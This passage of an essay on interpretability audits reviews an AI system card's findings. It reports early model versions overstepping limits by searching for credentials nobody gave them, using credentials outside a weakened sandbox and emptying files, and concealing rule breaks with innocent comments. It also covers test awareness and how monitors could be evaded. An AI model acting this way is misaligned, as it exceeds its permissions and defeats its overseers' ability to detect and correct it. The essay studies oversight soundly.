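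Agreement on tested cases also doesn't establish that something is absent. If neither auditor finds a feature for ethnicity, both may have missed it, or the model may represent ethnicity in a form that both autoencoders split into unrecognisable pieces. The bank could report that changing the applicant's apparent ethnicity made no difference in a stated number of files, but it shouldn't report that the model has no representation of ethnicity.

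A disclosed explanation would be easier to defend if the bank put its predictions first and used the feature's name only as a label. The bank could state which changes reverse the decision, how large the effect was compared with that of a random direction of the same size, and whether the result held with a second autoencoder trained from another seed. An auditor with a different list of features could then check each of these claims.

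## A published model audit, and who may look inside

An auditor needs access to the model to run such checks, and almost nobody outside the developer has enough access to the most capable models. The public has to rely on what the developer publishes, usually in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, runs to more than 240 pages, about thirty of which cover what researchers found inside the model.

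Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only selected partners could use it, for cybersecurity work, so most readers of the card couldn't query the model, let alone examine its activations.

### Methods and findings

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They also computed directions for emotions and personalities by contrasting activations, for example on stories about characters who felt a given emotion. They used both kinds of direction for steering.

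Their least familiar tool was the activation verbalizer, a language model that takes a single activation and describes it in ordinary English. A month after the card, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explained how to train one. They pair it with a reconstructor, a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

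$$h \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ }\; \text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\; \hat{h}$$

The pair's score improves as $\hat{h}$ gets closer to $h$, and training improves both models together. But a description can help with reconstruction without being true in every detail. "A nurse asks about a dose" might lead to a fairly good reconstruction of the activation for a medical question, even if nobody had mentioned a nurse. Anthropic warns in the card that the verbalizer may produce such false details, and classes the verbalizer as non-mechanistic. The researchers trust a concept only if it appears consistently in the verbalizer's descriptions, preferably at several tokens.

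| Question | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which training episodes deserve a closer look? | Autoencoder features | Several worrying episodes, some of which led to fixes |
| What makes destructive actions more likely? | Steering along emotion and personality directions | Calm raised the rate, while frustration and caution lowered it |
| Which internal changes explain bad habits acquired in training? | Comparing features before and after | No clear answer |
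| Does the model represent a test as a test without writing so? | Verbalizer and probe | Sometimes |
| Does that affect its behaviour? | Steering against the representation | Modestly, for some kinds of misbehaviour |

For the training episodes, the researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and found features for them. They flagged any transcript on which a feature's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Each feature would flag about one ordinary transcript in a hundred, so a Claude-based system sorted the results and people reviewed the most concerning ones. In one episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model planned this. The transcript showed that the files had been emptied, but the feature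 gave the reviewers a reason to read it.

Anthropic didn't use the features as a training signal. Doing so is risky, according to Astral Codex Ten, because if training penalises a concept along one direction, the model may come to represent it along another. The penalty would then stop working, and a monitor for the old direction would miss the concept.

To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the action and had the model continue. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it reason less before acting and do more damage. The researchers had searched a large set of directions for ones with an effect, which makes chance findings more likely. But in unsteered sessions, positive emotions were also stronger before destructive actions than before harmless continuations.

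Another experiment shows that a feature's label may explain little about the model's behavior. An early version of the model had searched for login credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Both strengthening and weakening the feature reduced the searching. With the feature strengthened, the model refused to go on, while with it weakened, the model never considered searching and did the task by ordinary means. A reader who knows only that the feature was active can't tell whether it encouraged the search or restrained it.

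In a few sessions, early versions of the model broke a rule and then made the violation harder to notice. Features associated with concealment were active, even when the model wrote a comment giving an innocent reason. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

The researchers failed to trace most changes in behaviour during training to particular features. Simply searching the text of the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had rewarded the same behaviour.

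### Three answers from the same readings

Behavioural tests are less informative if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Anthropic therefore looked for "unverbalized evaluation awareness", meaning internal signs that the model represents a situation as a test even though its text doesn't mention one. The researchers dropped scenarios that openly referred to testing, applied the verbalizer where each reply begins, and had another model grade the descriptions.

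The result depends heavily on the unit counted. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unverbalized. But only 71.3% of conversations were free of unverbalized awareness, and most full investigations, which can include several conversations, contained some. The gap arises largely because longer units include more turns in which awareness can appear. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Anthropic adds that some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation more openly, which may raise the figure for whole investigations.

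To check for false alarms, the researchers applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions inside the company. Only seven showed signs of test awareness, so the verbalizer doesn't find it everywhere, but false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

Retellings can easily lose these details. Astral Codex Ten gives the rate as 8–17%, which matches the card only if the upper figure includes the ambiguous turns. It also credits a linear probe with a result that came mainly from the verbalizer.

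Anthropic also suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring, with random directions as a control. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly through cooperation with harmful instructions, but stayed below the rates of two earlier Claude models without steering. This is the most useful result on test awareness because it indicates how far to trust the behavioural tests, though it comes from an early version of the model.

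### The card from November

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable so that everyone can use it. This time, ordinary readers could at least query a version of the model.

By then, Anthropic had turned its internal readings into a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of the company's automated behavioural tests, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts. This figure can't be compared with the 7.6%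 from April, which counted turns and applied a different rule.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a behavioural result for comparison. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside it.

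| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness | Scenarios in which the model used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 detected tests more often than Mythos 5.1, which may partly explain why it stayed in the sandbox more often. Opus 5.5 suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since it improved just as much with almost the same awareness as Mythos 5.1. But the comparison is only suggestive because the two columns come from different tests.

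An experiment that suppressed the awareness and measured the change in behaviour would be much better evidence. cheema complains that the November card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect, and that unclear wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell even how common the awareness is. If cheema is right, the November card has a more systematic measure than the April card but is less informative about what the measure implies.

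### Querying, seeing activations, holding weights

Readers can check the methods in the April card but not the findings. Anthropic has published papers on several of the methods, and anyone can try them on an open model. The findings, however, come from transcripts of training and internal use, and from analyses of early versions of the model that no outsider has. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the card because it had come from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, a mistake that hardly anyone outside the company could have caught.

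What an outsider can verify depends on the level of access:

| Access | What the outsider gets | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | The model's text, sometimes with word probabilities | Paired tests, LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals, asking the model for reasons |
| Seeing activations | The numbers at chosen layers for chosen texts | All of the above, plus probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers |
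| Holding the weights | The entire model | All of the above, plus ablation, steering, patching and attribution graphs |

In the invented example about income, an auditor who can read activations but not change them couldn't distinguish Model A from Model B without also querying them.

A developer could close much of this gap in access without giving up the weights. The auditor would specify an intervention, such as removing a direction at layer 20 while the model processes 500 loan files, and the developer would run it and return the outputs. Attribution graphs are harder to provide this way because someone has to train a transcoder first.

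A refused applicant usually has none of this access. A bank that uses a closed model through the developer's service can query it. If the bank runs an open-weight model instead, it holds the weights and can let an auditor try every method in the table, which is a practical reason to prefer such a model for decisions the bank may have to defend. Nearly all the internal findings about résumés, clinical notes and the chatbot dashboard came from open models, and Anthropic's staff produced the findings about Claude.

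### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act allows a public authority to ask for more. The Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these providers' duties under Articles 91 to 93. It can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Under Article 101, a provider that denies access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

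To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the provider's programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article mentions neither activations nor weights. Source code alone would reveal little, since what a model has learned is in its weights. But "other appropriate technical means" could reasonably cover interventions that the provider runs on request, though a provider might dispute this reading.

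These powers let the Commission supervise the provider. They don't entitle an applicant to an explanation of why she was refused, and confidentiality rules cover what the Commission learns. Orgad and colleagues also point out that researchers mostly can't yet verify that a dangerous mechanism is absent, even in open-weight models, which is a limit that legal powers can't remove.

### Evaluators inside the companies

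In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the company's first release after that call and named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Frontier Design among the outside testers. Both also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did the UK AI Security Institute. But testing a model before release is a much smaller commitment than working inside the company. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has yet embedded anyone in the way the pledges describe.

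The tests on Mythos 5.2 had obvious limits. METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical review of the card, thezvi gets the impression that METR could run few tests of its own. Some of the findings METR published are results that Anthropic had reported to it.

A separate METR report shows what outsiders can contribute when they obtain a company's internal figures. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2, which the company treated as not reached in the November card. thezvi argues that the company couldn't confidently rule out a factor of 2 from those numbers. One day after the release, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold,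 based on what it expected from future models. None of this required examining activations, so an embedded evaluator's access to records and staff may matter as much as access to the model.

### Should internal evidence be compulsory?

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that oversight should verify a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A model can produce acceptable outputs for bad reasons, and its maker can manipulate some explanations produced from outside the model. For instance, the maker can get SHAP to credit harmless facts while the model relies on a sensitive one. The paper calls for developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts, records that nobody can alter, and logs that link each output to the circuits behind it.

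They expect both regulators and private institutions to use this evidence. A certifier could repeat a standard intervention on each new version of a model, an insurer could price the risk of a fragile safety mechanism, and a hospital or bank could require traceability in its purchasing contracts. Such a log would at least preserve evidence of the computation behind the refused applicant's result until an expert could examine it.

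The proposal requires more than current methods can deliver. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic work needs a lot of expert labour and doesn't yet scale to the most advanced models. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model that fail under scrutiny. A legal duty to supply internal evidence could produce many such stories, especially since two different circuits can pass the same test. A log that names one circuit for every decision would look more conclusive than it is. No experiment in the paper shows that a model built this way would perform well enough for companies to adopt it.

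Orgad and colleagues blame both incentives and technique for how little interpretability research has changed anyone's decisions. Journals and conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". Many studies examine only how a small model predicts the next token, whereas users receive whole answers from large models. People outside the field find the tools too technical. Safety worries are greatest for closed models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect.

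They judge whether research can lead to action by how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action works. For explanations that people will use, the test is whether those people make better or faster decisions, understand the explanations, and get consistent ones for similar cases. For regulators, the methods should make oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as halting deployment, and people without technical training should be able to follow the results.

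Anthropic's April card does moderately well by this standard. Internal evidence from monitoring the training led the company to fix some problems, but the card doesn't show how many of them a reviewer would have found by reading the transcripts. The biggest decision in the card, to withhold the model from the public, rested on ordinary tests of what the model could do to software. The section on internals doesn't cover decisions about people, such as lending or hiring. The appendix on bias relies on outside tests, so a bank's compliance officer would find little there about how the model treats applicants.

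Compulsory disclosure would also carry risks. Weights are a developer's most valuable trade secret, and whoever obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and may be able to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Activations reveal less, though in bulk they could help a competitor copy a model. Publishing which features a company monitors might help someone evade the monitor. Sengupta and colleagues favour a compromise that other researchers call bounded opacity, in which each institution sees as much as its role requires. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in CK's credit case.

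Confidential access would not solve the problem of selection. In the April card, Anthropic chose the concepts, transcripts and features, and it describes its training episodes as a few examples out of many more. Selection can mislead even if every example is accurate, as it would if a bank published only the three refusals whose explanations looked best.

The auditor should choose the concepts and draw the sample of cases before seeing any results, and the developer should report every result, including interventions that changed nothing. The auditor could also ask the developer to train a known fault into a copy of the model and see whether the developer's methods find it. An embedded evaluator could watch these tests run on the version customers get, which someone sent an early copy can't do. She would still depend on the developer for access, so her contract would have to let her publish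 findings the developer dislikes.
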